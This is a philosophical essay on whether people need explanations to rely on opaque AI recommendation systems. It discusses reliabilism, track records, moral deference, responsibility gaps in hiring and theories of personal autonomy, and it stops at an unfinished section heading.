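Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, defend a view they call computational reliabilism. Their example is dose-AI, an imagined system that calculates doses of chemotherapy. On this view, doctors are justified in believing its results if the process that produces them yields trustworthy results most of the time. Evidence that it does comes from outside the algorithm. Developers can compare its outputs with known solutions and experimental data, and test whether its results are artefacts of the model. They can also review the results of earlier implementations and ask experts to judge the system's outputs.

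Durán and Jongsma argue that a doctor has no independent reason to believe the usual tools for explaining what a system did. These tools are themselves programs, which produce a heatmap or a decision tree that is supposed to represent what the system did, and the doctor cannot see how they work either. Durán and Jongsma do allow that such tools can add to the evidence that a system is reliable.

Schmidt, Putora and Fijten (2025) argue in *The Epistemic Cost of Opacity* that reliability is not enough for knowledge. In their example, an opaque system correctly predicts a patient's risk of recurring breast cancer, and the doctor believes the prediction. They argue that the doctor does not know the risk, even with evidence that the system is reliable, because AI systems can malfunction, the doctor cannot check whether this output is correct, and the stakes are high. On their view, the doctor's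 belief is true by luck and therefore is not knowledge.

This argument relies on a version of the safety condition, under which a belief counts as knowledge only if it could not easily have been wrong. People who read the right time off a stopped clock do not know the time, because they could easily have looked at another moment and been wrong. Schmidt and her colleagues use the doctor's perspective to judge what could easily have happened, and from that perspective the prediction could easily have been false.

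A doctor who relies on a medical system's correct output is only partly like someone who reads the right time from a stopped clock, because the clock is right twice a day and a good system is right most of the time. The doctor's luck must then come from being unable to tell a sound output from a malfunction. But doctors are in much the same position when they receive a potassium level from a laboratory, and most people would say that those doctors know the patient's potassium level. Perhaps the difference is that the laboratory can check its result by testing the sample again, whereas a prediction about the patient's next ten years can't be checked that way.

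The safety condition may also call for testing rather than explanations. According to *Machine Learning and Knowledge* (2023), a belief based on an algorithm's result is safe if it is true in all similar situations in which the algorithm gives the same result. Engineers can test for this by varying the inputs slightly and checking whether the outputs are still correct, without having to explain any of them. An opaque system might pass a test that a transparent one fails.

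Even if Schmidt and her colleagues are right, their argument does not show that premise 4 is true. A doctor who does not know that the cancer will return may still know that a system with a good record rates the risk as high, and may order extra scans for that reason. Premise 4 requires that people not know their own reasons, but this doctor only lacks knowledge about the patient.

### Reliable at what?

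A system's good record is evidence only that it is reliable at a particular task, which may not be the one its users care about.

Suppose a service recommends a hundred films to Marta over a year and advertises that its predictions are 90 per cent accurate. If it predicts which films she will click on, she clicks on 90. If she enjoys 40 per cent of those and gets nothing from the films she skips, 36 of the recommendations please her. If the service instead predicts which films will please her, with the same accuracy, 90 of them do.

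The advertisement is true in both cases. If Marta enjoys about half the films she finds by herself, she would be better off ignoring the first service and much better off following the second. Only the second service passes Raz's normal justification test. So a track record justifies reliance only if the person relying on it knows what counted as success.

The same problem has come up in medicine, with much higher stakes. Rich Caruana and colleagues (2015) discussed models that predict which pneumonia patients will die. Surprisingly, patients with asthma were at lower risk in the data, but only because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care. Predictions based on this pattern were accurate for patients who received the usual treatment, but a hospital that used them to decide whom to send home would have put asthmatic patients in great danger.

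A doctor who knew that the model predicts deaths under usual care could avoid this mistake without knowing how the model works. Caruana and his colleagues instead preferred less accurate models that people could read and correct. They have a point, because reading a model is one way to discover that it has learned to predict something other than what its designers intended.

A system's track record is also specific to particular places and groups of people. Durán and Jongsma mention that IBM's cancer system, Watson for Oncology, was not equally reliable at the Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York and the Rigshospitalet in Copenhagen. In *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026) imagine a loan officer whose scoring system labels an applicant high-risk. The applicant has an irregular but legitimate income, and the officer knows that the system's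 data include too few gig workers. He follows the system anyway because it has generally served him well. Jovchevski and his colleagues accept that deferring to a system can be rational, particularly when it far outperforms people at tasks they cannot check. But the officer's good experience is mostly with other sorts of applicants, so it is weak evidence that the system is right about this one.

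These examples suggest replacing premise 3 with a weaker premise: people can reasonably rely on a recommendation only if they have some idea what it is reliable at and for whom, and that is something they want. This is part of what Bartmann means by a rationale, but it is much less than the list of features that premise 6 requires. A service could mostly meet this condition with one true sentence, such as "we rank films by how likely you are to finish them", and some figures on how often people with similar habits were glad they had finished a film.

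Marta can follow film recommendations without knowing the reasons for them because she keeps track of how well they work. A recommendation succeeds if she enjoys the film, and she finds that out within two hours. But her record can't include the better films she never saw, and if the company changes how it ranks films without telling her, her year of evidence will be about the old system.

People choose a pension or a degree once or twice and may not learn for decades whether they chose well. They cannot keep their own record of how good the advice is, so they have to rely on someone else's. *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2022) gives two reasons why opaque systems are tolerable in medicine. Trials can measure a system's accuracy over time, and doctors and patients want the same thing in a well-functioning health service. The paper concludes that the medical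 case does not generalise widely. It clearly does not extend to social media feeds ranked by engagement.

### Advice about what is good

Unlike a weather forecast, a recommendation concerns what is good or worth doing, and some philosophers think people should not take such things on trust. The objection to Bartmann has so far been stated as if recommendations were like forecasts.

Alison Hills made the best-known argument for this about morality in *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009). She imagined Eleanor, who enjoys eating meat but has begun to see that it raises moral questions. Instead of thinking them through, Eleanor asks a friend she knows to be reliable, who tells her that eating meat is wrong, and she believes it. Hills granted that Eleanor might now know that eating meat is wrong, but argued that she lacks moral understanding, which includes being able to explain why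 it is wrong and to draw the right conclusions about similar cases. For instance, she could not say whether eating oysters is also wrong. When she turns down a steak, she does the right thing, but not for the reasons that make it right.

Critics reply that deferring to others about morality is often admirable. Paulina Sliwa's *In Defense of Moral Testimony* (2012) pointed out that people ordinarily ask friends for moral advice when they are torn or suspect themselves of bias, and that nothing seems wrong with this. David Enoch's *A Defense of Moral Deference* (2014) argued that people who insist on their own moral judgment when they know someone else's is better expose others to an avoidable risk of being wronged. Enoch seems right about decisions that could seriously harm other people, because it would be self-indulgent to risk harming them for the sake of one's own moral understanding.

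His argument is weaker for the personal decisions that Bartmann discusses, because nobody else suffers if Marta picks a dull film. But she does lose something like what Eleanor loses, since after a year of good recommendations she may be no better at telling which films she will like.

But people also lose this kind of understanding when they defer about facts. *Critical Engagement* argues that doctors who can assess an AI model's reasons, as they would a colleague's, improve their own judgments. Lange worries that specialists who always defer will lose the skill they need to catch the system's mistakes. A radiologist who defers about shadows on a scan gives up much the same thing as Eleanor, although the radiologist's question is factual rather than moral.

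A clearer difference is that moral advice is harder to check. Eleanor can establish that her friend has been right about ethics 90 times in a hundred only by using her own moral judgment, which is what she was unsure of. Marta can check advice about films because she can tell whether a film pleased her. Advice about taste is therefore in some ways better suited to being relied on than moral advice, even though both involve value judgments.

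Many recommendations fall between the two, because they combine a prediction with a judgment about which outcomes matter more. Durán and Jongsma, who are otherwise sympathetic to opaque systems, describe an algorithm that detects a raised risk of late-onset sepsis, a dangerous infection, in a premature baby. Some doctors would give antibiotics at once. Others would wait for the first symptoms, because antibiotics have side effects and the baby may never develop the infection. Both groups would say they are putting safety first, and they can agree on the size of the risk.

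If the system went further and recommended antibiotics, a record of accurate predictions could not show that the recommendation was right. The baby's parents would also need to know how the system weighed an untreated infection against unnecessary treatment, which is what Bartmann means by a standard. He is right that people need to know the standard behind recommendations of this kind, but they still do not need to know which features of the baby's records the system used to estimate the risk.

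Durán and Jongsma see a similar problem with a system that ranks treatments by how long patients are likely to live. They suggest that such systems offer several suitable treatments, with information about risks and side effects, for doctor and patient to discuss. Some patients would accept a shorter life with less suffering. These patients can rely on the system's survival estimates, but they need to know that it ranks treatments by survival.

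## Disagreement between a person and a system

Marta risks only a dull evening if she follows a bad recommendation, but many people use recommendations to make decisions about others. Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022), in *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, argue that these people often need an explanation, because without one there may be nobody morally responsible for the decision. Their requirement is close to Bartmann's, but it does not depend on whether the decision is the person's own.

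In their main example, Herbert, a personnel manager, has to fill an important management post, and April, a Black woman, applies for it. If Herbert turned April down because of her race and gender, she could blame him and perhaps take legal action. Suppose instead that the company's software ranks the applicants and rejects April automatically, for equally bad reasons. No person rejected her, so there may be no one to blame. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap.

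The developers and the company that bought the software may have done everything anyone could expect of them, so April may have no good reason to blame them. Eva Schmidt, one of the four philosophers, describes such a case in the Lamarr Institute's *That wasn't me!* The developers test for bias and find none, and an independent organisation certifies the system, but it treats applicants with a particular combination of race and gender unfairly. Baum and colleagues would therefore often let the system only recommend and leave the final decision to a person. They want someone to be responsible because people who can be blamed have an incentive to be careful, and because April, unlike the victim of a natural disaster, should be able to demand an apology.

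### What Herbert needs to know

Putting Herbert in charge is not enough, because people are morally responsible for an action only if they know, or are in a position to know, what they are doing. Philosophers call this the epistemic condition on moral responsibility. Suppose a woman flips a switch to turn on a light and, in a way she could not have foreseen, electrocutes her neighbour. She is responsible for turning on the light but not for electrocuting her neighbour, although she did both by flipping the switch.

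If Herbert rejects April on the system's recommendation and has good reason to trust the system's accreditation, he knows he is rejecting April but not that he is discriminating against her. An explanation could alert him to the discrimination even if the system never uses race directly. If Herbert learns that April's university, hobbies and postcode counted heavily, he may notice that the university is a historically Black one and check how the system ranked similar applicants from other universities.

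One could object that this asks for too much knowledge. People blame drivers for the risk of overtaking on a blind bend, even when the drivers do not know that a car is coming. If Herbert knows that hiring systems are sometimes biased, perhaps he is responsible for taking a risk with April's application, even without an explanation. But it is easier to blame someone for taking a risk when there was a safer option, and Herbert may not know which option is safer.

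### Herbert's dilemma

In a second version of the story, Herbert reads the ten best applications himself and puts April in his top three. She has more relevant experience than most and excellent grades from Yale, speaks a useful foreign language, and has worked abroad. These are good but not conclusive reasons to keep considering her. The system then leaves her out of its top three and gives no explanation.

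Herbert may be right, in which case the system may have a bug or a bias. Or the system may have detected a pattern that he missed. For example, people with April's combination of strengths may soon leave for better jobs. He cannot tell which, so Baum and colleagues conclude that his decision will be arbitrary whatever he does. Even if he wanted to harm the company by hiring someone unsuitable, he would not know whether to pick April.

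They present this as a dilemma for anyone who gives a human decision-maker an unexplained recommendation. If the system agrees with Herbert, the recommendation is pointless, because he would have made the same decision anyway. If it disagrees and his own reasons are not conclusive, he can only decide arbitrarily, so he cannot bear the responsibility the company put him there to bear.

### How often each of them is right

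Whether Herbert's decision has to be arbitrary depends on how reliable he and the system are. Suppose April is equally likely to belong in the top three or not, Herbert's errors are independent of the system's, and he is right 70 per cent of the time.

If Herbert and the system are each right 70 per cent of the time, then in 100 such decisions each is right alone in 21 (100 × 0.7 × 0.3). When they disagree, each is therefore 50 per cent likely to be right. If the system is instead right 90 per cent of the time, it alone is right in 27 decisions and Herbert alone in 7, so the system is right in 27 of their 34 disagreements, or about 79 per cent. In general, if Herbert is right with probability *h* and the system with probability *s*, the chance that the system is right when they disagree is *s*(1 − *h*) / [*s*(1 − *h*) + *h*(1 − *s*)].

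| System's accuracy | Disagreements in 100 decisions | Herbert right when they disagree | System right when they disagree | Both right when they agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 | 70% | 30% | 70% |
| 70% | 42 | 50% | 50% | 84% |
| 90% | 34 | 21% | 79% | 95% |

Herbert might as well toss a coin only if he and the system are equally reliable. Philosophers call similar cases peer disagreement. As *More hope for conciliationism* (2025) describes the puzzle, learning that a peer disagrees seems to be a reason to change one's mind, but the original evidence still supports the original view. In Herbert's case, April's grades are as good as they were before he saw the system's list.

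Even this tie depends on both answers being equally likely, which does not fit the story very well, because Herbert is choosing three people out of ten. If he and the system each judge 70 per cent of the strong applicants and 70 per cent of the weak ones correctly, their opposite verdicts cancel out. April then has the same three-in-ten chance that every applicant had at the start, so leaving her out would be the better bet.

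Suppose an explanation shows that the system's output about April rests on a factor, such as her postcode, that makes it no better than chance in her case. The top row of the table then applies, and Herbert's judgment is again 70 per cent likely to be right. Explanations like this could improve his decisions. Consider a system that is right 90 per cent of the time in half of all cases and 50 per cent of the time in the other half, which makes it right 70 per cent of the time overall. If Herbert cannot tell which half a case belongs to, he will be right 70 per cent of the time whether he follows the system or his own judgment. If explanations let him tell, he can follow the system in the first half and his own judgment in the second, and be right 80 per cent of the time.

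Herbert needs to know how reliable the system is in April's case. Learning its reasons is one way to find out, but a warning light would do just as well.

### Track records in hiring

Baum and colleagues concede in a footnote that a decision-maker can sometimes use the system's track record, or their own, to settle a disagreement without being arbitrary. But they argue that the two records will often be equally good or bad, and that for some tasks, such as finding the best applicant, a record is hard to establish.

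The reply about equal records is not very convincing, because two records will seldom be exactly equal. If the system is right 75 per cent of the time and Herbert 70 per cent, the system will be right in about 56 per cent of their disagreements, which gives him a weak reason to follow it. However, he may well not know which record is better.

Measuring success is a more serious difficulty. Robbins (2025), in *When is Explainable AI Useful?*, contrasts hiring systems with systems that classify moles. A biopsy can show whether a mole is cancerous, but nothing comparable can show that someone was the best candidate. The person Herbert hires may do well even though a better applicant was turned down, and hiring committees disagree about what makes a candidate good. The company will see how its new manager performs, but if it rejects April, it will never see how she would have done. It might know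 how often the people its system ranked highly were still there two years later, but that shows only how well the system predicts who stays.

So Herbert will often be unable to fill in the table. This helps the argument for explanations but causes a problem for the example. Herbert takes the system's disagreement seriously because a trustworthy watchdog has accredited the system as reliable. If success in hiring is so hard to measure, it is unclear what the watchdog measured, or why Herbert should worry when the system disagrees with him.

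A good track record also would not weaken the argument about discrimination. If Herbert follows the system because he knows it is right in 79 per cent of their disagreements, his decision is not arbitrary, but he still does not know whether bias kept April off the list. And if he follows the system every time they disagree, he will be right 90 per cent of the time, as often as the system would be without him, so his main role would be to give April a person to hold responsible.

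In practice, people do not use a system's track record well. *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* (Buijsman, 2026) describes an experiment by Schemmer and colleagues in which people judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive. They were right 55.5 per cent of the time without help and 53.9 per cent with help from a system that was right 86 per cent of the time. When they disagreed with the system, they kept their own answer in 72 per cent of cases. If their errors were independent of the system's, the system would have been right in about 83 per cent of those disagreements.

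People can also go wrong by relying too much on a good system. In a study by Dell'Acqua that Buijsman reports, 181 professional recruiters assessed 44 job candidates with the help of an AI system. Recruiters whose system was 85 per cent accurate did worse and spent less time on the task than those whose system was 75 per cent accurate.

### When the two agree

The last column of the table shows that Herbert learns something from a recommendation that agrees with him. On his own he is right 70 per cent of the time, but when an equally reliable system agrees with him, he is right 84 per cent of the time. The difference matters if he still has something to decide, such as whether to hold a second interview. Suppose he skips it only when he is at least 80 per cent sure. Without the system he has to hold a second interview every time. With it, even if it gives no explanation, he can skip 58 in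 every 100 and spend the time on the cases where he and the system disagree.

Agreement between two machines has a similar effect. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams of people answered questions with help from two AI agents. Teams were highly accurate when they switched to an answer both agents gave, and they ignored good advice much less often when the agents agreed than when the agents disagreed.

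However, agreement is weaker evidence that a decision is right if the two parties tend to make the same mistakes. A hiring system that learned from past decisions by people like Herbert will probably share some of his prejudices. Suppose he and the system are each right 70 per cent of the time, but are both wrong in 20 decisions out of 100. If their errors were independent, they would both be wrong in only 9. They now agree in 80 decisions and are right in 60 of those, which is 75 per cent. The system's agreement therefore makes Herbert only slightly more likely to be right, though he may feel much surer.

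In *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026) call this danger "false confirmation", where a doctor and an AI system reach the same wrong answer and the doctor stops asking questions. An explanation could help here. If Herbert and the system both favoured an applicant because of the same impressive line on a CV, their agreement is weak evidence that the choice is right, since the line may be false. Baum and colleagues could therefore have argued for explanations when person and system agree, instead of calling recommendations in such cases pointless.

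### Disagreements of fact and of relation

To settle a disagreement with the system, Herbert has to find out what it is about. Baum and colleagues distinguish two kinds, one of which is a disagreement of fact, where he and the system have different information. For example, he may wrongly believe that April has more relevant experience than the other applicants. If the explanation is that she ranked lower because she has less, he can reread her CV.

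In a disagreement of relation, the person and the system have the same information, but it counts differently for each. Suppose Herbert and the system both have the information that Yale admitted April after her mother bribed the university. For the system, the bribe cancels the value of the Yale degree and counts against April, as evidence that she lacks integrity. Herbert, who in this version has low moral standards, agrees that the degree is worthless, but he counts the bribe in April's favour because it shows that her family is rich and well connected.

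Herbert therefore needs to know which facts the system relied on, whether each counted for or against April, and how much. It would not be enough to tell him that the system would have recommended April if her mother had not paid the bribe. That leaves open whether the bribe counted against April or only stopped her degree from counting in her favour. Herbert agrees with only one of these, and if the system treated the bribe the other way, they have a disagreement of relation, which is a disagreement about the standard.

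Pozzi and colleagues describe a medical case that contains both kinds of disagreement. A 75-year-old patient with a history of bleeding has a small blood clot in the lung. An imagined system called PE-TER recommends a full dose of blood thinners, while the patient's doctor would give no drugs and monitor the patient closely. The doctor has seen that the patient is stable and has heard about the patient's bad experiences with blood thinners, but the system has neither piece of information. The two recommendations may also guard against different risks, the system's against the clot and the doctor's against bleeding.

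The doctor might settle on a short course of blood thinners, which neither she nor the system first proposed. Herbert also has options beyond the two in the dilemma. He could call April's former employer or invite four people instead of three.

Hearing the system's reasons may not resolve the disagreement either. Robbins points out that when members of a hiring committee name a criterion, their colleagues can reasonably ask why it matters, so naming one achieves little by itself. If Herbert learns that April ranked low because applicants like her soon leave, he still has to decide whether this is true and how much it matters. But he can check how long the company's previous managers stayed, which he would not have thought to do if the system had given him only a list of names.

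The company could also use the system for something other than ranking applicants. Buijsman proposes that people use opaque systems in roles where they can still explain the final decision without referring to the system. If a system estimated how long each applicant was likely to stay, Herbert could weigh that against April's experience and explain his decision to her. He would still need evidence that the estimates were accurate, but the company can collect that for the people it hires.

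### Reasons without awareness

Baum and colleagues want explanations to give the system's motivating reasons, because systems make mistakes and a motivating reason can be false. If the system ranked April low because a record wrongly showed that she never finished her degree, Herbert needs to know about that record. An explanation that listed only genuine reasons against hiring her would hide the mistake.

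Baum and colleagues use the term "motivating reasons" in a functional sense, for the pieces of information that play a certain role in determining a system's output. The system does not have to be aware of them, although most philosophers think that acting for a reason requires some awareness of it. Baum and colleagues admit that a neural network may contain nothing that resembles a process of reasoning, or that its reasoning may be too complicated for people to follow. They suggest approximating the network with a simpler model that gives similar outputs in similar cases.

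Graff (2025) replies directly in *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations*, arguing that this stretches the idea of a reason too far. On one family of views, a reason explanation identifies the states that led to a decision, and Graff finds it unclear how anything in a black-box model could amount to treating a fact as counting in favour of something. On another, a reason explanation shows what made the decision seem good to the decision-maker, which assumes that the decision-maker has recognisable concerns and beliefs. Graff thinks black-box models do not meet this condition, and that talking about their reasons may lead users to rely on them too much.

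Schmidt, Baum and colleagues have since defended their original argument. In *The Reasons of AI Systems*, they start from the premise that people use AI systems because they work so well, and argue that it can be fitting to explain the systems' outputs by practical reasons. *Explaining Neural Networks with Reasons* (2025) offers a technical method for doing something like this.

Herbert can probably do most of what he needs to without settling this dispute. To discover the faulty record, he only has to know that it lowered April's rank, which he could learn from a causal explanation of the kind Graff prefers. He could also learn from it whether her time abroad raised or lowered her rank, and by how much.

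The system could not provide Herbert with a reason why time abroad should count against anyone. He could ask a colleague for one, and if she answered that such people get restless, he could expect her to apply the same rule to the next applicant. *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons* rejects the argument that simplified reasons should be enough for algorithms because they are usually enough for people. This comparison supports the paper's position, since an approximation of how the system treated April does not commit it to treating the next applicant the same way.

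### When the stakes are low

In a footnote, Baum and colleagues say it would be desirable in principle for someone to be responsible for every film recommendation on a streaming service, since these can be discriminatory too. They exempt such recommendations because the stakes are plausibly too low to justify the effort.

An argument with this exemption cannot support requiring an explanation for every recommendation. It supports explanations where someone could be seriously wronged and where the best way to make someone responsible is to have a person decide with an explanation available. Marta's choice of film meets neither condition.

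Bartmann's argument has no such limit. If following an unexplained recommendation makes a decision alien to the person who made it, that should be as true of choosing a film as of choosing a career. He could plausibly say that self-alienation matters less in small decisions, but then he would have to weigh the benefit of an explanation against the effort of providing it, and the requirement to explain would no longer apply to recommendations in general.

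A single recommendation can also matter much less than the system that makes it. Suppose a streaming service places films by women slightly lower in every member's list. Some directors may lose their careers, even though no viewer loses much. These directors are decision-subjects, people about whom someone else makes a decision, and their complaint is much like April's. They would have good reason to demand that the company find out why its system ranks their films lower, but explaining each evening's recommendations to Marta would help them little.

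## What makes a decision one's own

According to premise 5, a decision is alien to people who do not know the reason for it. Marta knows why she follows her streaming service, but Bartmann could reply that this is not enough, because she cannot say what is good about the film and perhaps the decision is hers only if she can. It is hard to have clear intuitions about this when only one evening is at stake, so a larger decision is a more helpful example.

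Suppose Marta wants to take a course on Tuesday evenings but does not want to read through the 240 in the local college's catalogue. The college has a system that recommends one course, without an explanation, based on her answers to a questionnaire. She knows nobody can tell her how it chooses. Two of her friends enjoyed the courses it recommended to them, so she decides to take whichever course it recommends unless something is obviously wrong with that course. It recommends bookbinding. She enrols, likes it, and says she would do the same again next year.

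Most accounts of autonomy combine two kinds of condition, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Competency conditions require abilities such as rational thought and self-control, and authenticity conditions require that the desires and values a person acts on be in some sense their own. Marta is a competent adult, so if her enrolment is not her own decision, it is probably because it fails an authenticity condition.

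### Endorsing one's desires

In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), Harry Frankfurt argued that persons are distinctive because they care which of their desires move them to act. He imagined two drug addicts. The unwilling addict craves the drug but wants to be moved instead by his desire to stay off it. In a passage quoted in course notes from Pomona College, Frankfurt wrote that this addict can meaningfully say that the force moving him to take the drug is not his own. The willing addict is just as unable to stop, but he is glad to be addicted.

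Marta resembles the willing addict, except that she could stop. She wants to take the course the system picks, and she is happy for that desire to move her. Frankfurt later required endorsement to be wholehearted, and hers is. On his account the decision is her own, and it makes no difference that she doesn't know why the system picked bookbinding.

Knowing the reasons would not be enough on this account either. A pharmacologist who became an unwilling addict could explain his craving in detail, but it would still be alien to him. If Marta were ashamed of letting software run her life but could not break the habit, learning the reasons for its recommendation would not make the enrolment more her own.

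Frankfurt's account has well-known problems. Manipulation may produce a person's endorsement of a desire just as it may produce the desire, and testing the endorsement by asking whether the person endorses it too leads to a regress. Marta may be content to hand over her choices only because years of using apps have made choosing feel like a chore. Some people will also find it absurd that the willing addict acts autonomously when he could not have done anything else. *Frankfurt's Unwilling and Willing Addicts* (2017) defends Frankfurt's view that the willing addict is morally responsible for taking the drug and the unwilling one is not. It argues that both lack control, but only the willing addict expresses himself in what he does. Marta's case does not depend on whether the willing addict is autonomous, since she would have turned down a course that clashed with her job.

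### How the desire came about

In *Autonomy, Self-Knowledge, and Liberal Legitimacy*, John Christman deals with manipulation by adding a condition about a person's history. He asks whether people would feel deeply alienated from a trait if they reflected on it in light of how it came about. Alienated people feel more than mild regret. They experience the trait as a constraint from outside, and they want to repudiate it and resist its effects. His example is a woman who discovers that she is devoted to revolutionary activities only because she was once kidnapped and tortured, which she had forgotten. If she would disown her devotion on learning this, she was not autonomous in it, however sincerely she endorsed it before.

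The test of whether a trait is a person's own is their attitude to it, given its history. Disliking the history doesn't by itself mean the trait isn't their own. As Christman points out, someone may think their upbringing was too strict and still accept how they turned out.

Suppose the college's system favours courses that are short of students. If Marta found out, she might not mind, because she is enjoying bookbinding. Or she might feel used and want to give it up. She is autonomous in the first case but not in the second, although she was equally ignorant in both before finding out. So on this account too, ignorance is not what makes a decision alien.

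The account still partly supports Bartmann. Its test is how Marta would feel if she knew the history, but an opaque system prevents her from learning it, so she may have failed the test and have no way to find out.

Marta has at least faced the fact that the system is opaque. An earlier version of the account, which Mele quotes in *History and Personal Autonomy* (1993), requires that people did not resist a desire's development when they paid attention to it, or would not have resisted if they had paid attention. Marta paid as much attention to the process as she could and did not mind it. But she agreed without knowing the details, some of which might have changed her mind.

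It seems reasonable that the college should tell her about any influences on the recommendation that would appall her, such as its need to fill its bookbinding class. It probably doesn't need to tell her how much weight the system gave to her answer to question seven, because it is hard to imagine anyone being appalled by that. A college that followed this rule would disclose much less than premise 6 demands, and it could follow it even if its engineers did not understand the model.

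### Responding to reasons

On Frankfurt's account, autonomy depends only on how a person's own attitudes fit together. Other philosophers think autonomous people must also be responsive to the reasons there actually are. In *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, Bonicalzi, De Caro and Giovanola (2023) apply both approaches to recommender systems. They take John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza to hold that people act autonomously when they grasp the relevant reasons for acting one way or another, and so exert a form of control over what they do. Susan Wolf's example of someone who fails to grasp such reasons is JoJo, a dictator's son who grows up as cruel as his father and wholeheartedly approves of his own cruelty.

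This approach gives premise 5 more support. Suppose bookbinding suits Marta because she is good with her hands and likes to work quietly after a day of phone calls. She did not have these facts in mind when she enrolled. She would still have enrolled if she had been clumsy and the system had recommended bookbinding anyway.

But she did respond to some reasons. She would have refused taxidermy or a course that cost 900 euros, and she would not have used the system if her friends had hated their courses. Her decision may also respond to reasons she did not think of, if the system picked bookbinding because of her answers about her hands and her job. People who hire an accountant file tax returns that respond to rules they have never read, and nobody thinks the returns are not their own. A critic could object that the responsiveness then belongs to the accountant or the college's computer, not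 the person. Fischer and Ravizza require the mechanism behind an action to be the agent's own, but they think people make a mechanism their own by taking responsibility for acting on it. It isn't obvious whether they would accept a mechanism that runs partly on someone else's server.

On this account, Marta's choice is more autonomous the more readily she would notice and reject a bad recommendation, which is easier with an evening class than with a pension.

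Kant's view is stricter, and probably the closest to Bartmann's. Laitinen and Sahlgren (2021), in *AI Systems and Respect for Human Autonomy*, explain that Kant called people heteronomous, meaning governed by something other than themselves, if they blindly obeyed an authority or chose arbitrarily without considered reasons. Someone who would take any course the system recommended fits this description. Marta has thought about whether to trust the system and has set limits on what she will accept, so her obedience is not blind. Laitinen and Sahlgren add that how much a loss of autonomy matters depends on what it concerns, citing Charles Taylor's observation that restrictions on religious practice are serious, while having to stop at a red light hardly counts as a violation.

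### Having the last word

David Enoch (2017) thinks that people conflate two concerns when they talk about autonomy. In *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, he describes a dinner at which his daughter, worried about his health, won't pass him the salt. He insists that it is his body and his life. If she still refuses, she offends against his autonomy, even though he has no deep commitment to salt and going without it does not estrange him from anything he cares about. She has denied him the final say on something that is his to decide. Enoch calls this concern sovereignty.

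The other concern is non-alienation, which is about whether people's lives fit their deep commitments. Enoch imagines two unconscious patients who need a blood transfusion but would refuse it, a woman because she is a Christian Scientist and a man because he is afraid of needles. Enoch thinks it is permissible to give the man blood, and more problematic to give it to the woman. The man may see his fear as something to overcome, while the woman sees her faith as part of who she is, so treating her against it is a kind of assault on her self.

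The distinction matters for systems that predict what people want. Enoch argues that what people would have agreed to can sometimes settle a worry about alienation, but never one about sovereignty. If Marta's employer correctly predicted that she would love bookbinding and signed her up for a class without asking, the class might fit her commitments, but the employer would still have taken the decision away from her. Explaining the prediction to her would not change that. The college's system leaves her sovereignty intact because she chose to use it and could have rejected the result.

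Marta could still end up alienated from her choice. Suppose she is a vegan, and her bookbinding class starts covering books in calfskin partway through. Nobody overrode her decision, but she is now spending her evenings on something she objects to. She lacked a fact about the course that she could have found in the catalogue. A complete explanation of the system's recommendation might not have mentioned leather, since leather may have played no part in it.

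In the later paper *Autonomy as Non‐alienation, Autonomy as Sovereignty, and Politics*, Enoch (2022) describes autonomy as a feature of whole lives and assumes that a life is better, other things being equal, if the person's own values and choices shape it to a considerable extent. One evening class makes little difference to this. But suppose Marta let systems choose her flat, her job and her friends as well. She might endorse every choice and make the final decision each time, yet her own choices would have shaped her life much less than most people's do. Bartmann's worry is more convincing about a life like this than about any single decision in it, and it would apply even if Marta knew the systems' reasons.

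### Skills and values that change over time

Recent work on AI examines how using such systems for years affects people. *Autonomy by Design* (Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez, 2025) is about autonomy within a domain of skill, such as medicine or finance. Marta has no particular skill in choosing evening classes, but the college may have a skilled adviser who used to interview applicants and now mostly passes on what the system picks.

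The adviser's first difficulty is that the system gives no sign when it is going wrong. Buijsman and colleagues contrast this with an MRI scanner. Radiologists can see when a patient has stopped holding their breath, and they pause the scan because they know the image will be poor. The adviser gets no such signal when, for example, an applicant is deaf and the questionnaire never asked about hearing. She cannot tell when to rely on the system and when to stop and think, so she cannot tell whether her decisions achieve what she wants.

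On this argument from competence, opacity threatens autonomy even if the adviser feels no alienation. But an explanation is only one remedy. Buijsman and colleagues suggest warnings, which they call defeaters, that give users evidence against an output. For example, a system can flag a case unlike the data it learned from. They also discuss NarxCare, an American system that uses patients' purchase records, which can include painkillers for their pets, to predict whether they are addicted to opioids. A second program that highlighted prescriptions from vets would help a doctor recognize when to doubt the score, without explaining how NarxCare had arrived at it.

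Skills can also fade, or never develop. In a study by Darvishi and colleagues, students reviewed each other's work with prompts from an AI tool. When the researchers took the tool away, the students wrote shorter and more generic comments. The study did not follow them for long, so it shows dependence on the tool more clearly than loss of skill. Buijsman and colleagues do not think every such loss matters. Calculators have made people worse at mental arithmetic, and programmers may reasonably give up some of their ability to write code if an assistant helps them produce better code. People often give up autonomy in a small task to gain it in pursuing a larger goal. Marta may have done this by not reading 240 course descriptions.

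Buijsman and colleagues are more worried about changes in what people value. Jakesch and colleagues asked people to write about whether social media is good for society, with help from a writing assistant that the researchers had biased one way or the other. The participants' posts leaned the assistant's way, and so did the opinions they reported afterwards. Only 10 per cent noticed the bias when it matched their existing view, and only 30 per cent did when it contradicted that view. Buijsman and colleagues infer from studies like this that people may gradually take on a system's values without noticing. They propose that a change of values is authentic only if the person could in principle become aware of it, because otherwise the person cannot judge whether it fits who they are.

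This condition resembles premise 5, but it applies to changes in a person's values rather than to each decision. The evidence for it is still limited, since a shift measured just after one writing session may not last or build up. It is also unclear how much explanations would help, because a writer's opinion might drift even if the assistant gave a sensible reason for every sentence it proposed.

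Ignorance can also lead people to act against values they already have. Buijsman and colleagues take an example from Brett Karlan, in which a hiring manager who is committed to treating applicants fairly uses a filter to cut 250 applications to five or six. If the filter is biased, she has unknowingly acted against that commitment, and she could reasonably say that the shortlist is not what she wanted. If the filter is fair, she knows just as little about it but has no such objection.

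### What recommendations tell people about themselves

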